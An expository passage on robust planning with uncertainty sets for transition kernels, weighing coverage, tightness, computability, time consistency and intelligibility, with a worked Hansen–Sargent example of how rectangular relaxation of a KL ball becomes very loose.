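A planner might want a rule for choosing the set to satisfy five demands. The set should contain the deployed kernel with a stated probability (coverage) and be no larger than necessary (tightness). The planner should be able to compute a policy (computability) and still want to follow it later (consistency over time). The user should understand the choices behind it (intelligibility).

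Coverage conflicts with tightness whenever the size of a possible change is uncertain. An L1 radius of 0.4 covers the harmful shift, but it guarantees only 4 for an action that is worth 6 if nothing changes. Tightness also conflicts with computability. The least conservative set for a given decay rate of disappointment lets all rows of the kernel share one budget, which makes even evaluating a policy hard in general.

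Rectangular sets help with both computability and consistency over time, so these two demands tend to go together. The drawback is that a rectangular set can be loose, and Hansen and Sargent show that one built to contain a KL ball can be extremely loose. They consider a two-step problem in which the divergence of the whole model is limited to 0.05 and a warning light comes on in the first step with a nominal probability of 0.04. Any change to what happens after the warning is weighted by the warning's probability when it is added to the total divergence. An adversary can use about 0.041 of the limit to make the warning almost impossible, which leaves 0.009 for changing what follows it. Because the warning now has almost no probability, that remainder allows an enormous change.

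This does little harm in the original set, since the warning almost never comes on. But the rectangular enlargement also combines the changed outcomes with the warning's ordinary probability of 0.04. After a warning, the adversary can then choose any distribution over the outcomes that the nominal model allows. The same is true for every first-step event with nominal probability below 0.049. For an event with probability 0.1, the limit rises to about 0.67, more than thirteen times the original 0.05.

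Hansen and Sargent avoid this by using a set only for specific models that the planner can list or describe with a few parameters. For unspecified errors in those models, they use a penalty on relative entropy (the KL divergence). The resulting plans are consistent over time without the huge set. But the planner has to choose the size of the penalty, which few users could judge from experience, so the solution is somewhat less intelligible.

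Making the set easy to understand can also conflict with keeping it tight. Total variation is probably the easiest distance for a doctor to judge. But if she has in mind slightly more frequent complications, a radius of 0.1 is far too large, because it also lets one patient in ten suffer the worst outcome on the list. A chi-square radius of 0.05 might fit her view better, but she would find it hard to check that number herself.

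The detection error is easy to explain as the chance of picking the wrong model, but a user who sets it to 10% may not realise that the set will exclude the harmful shift once there are a few dozen old records.
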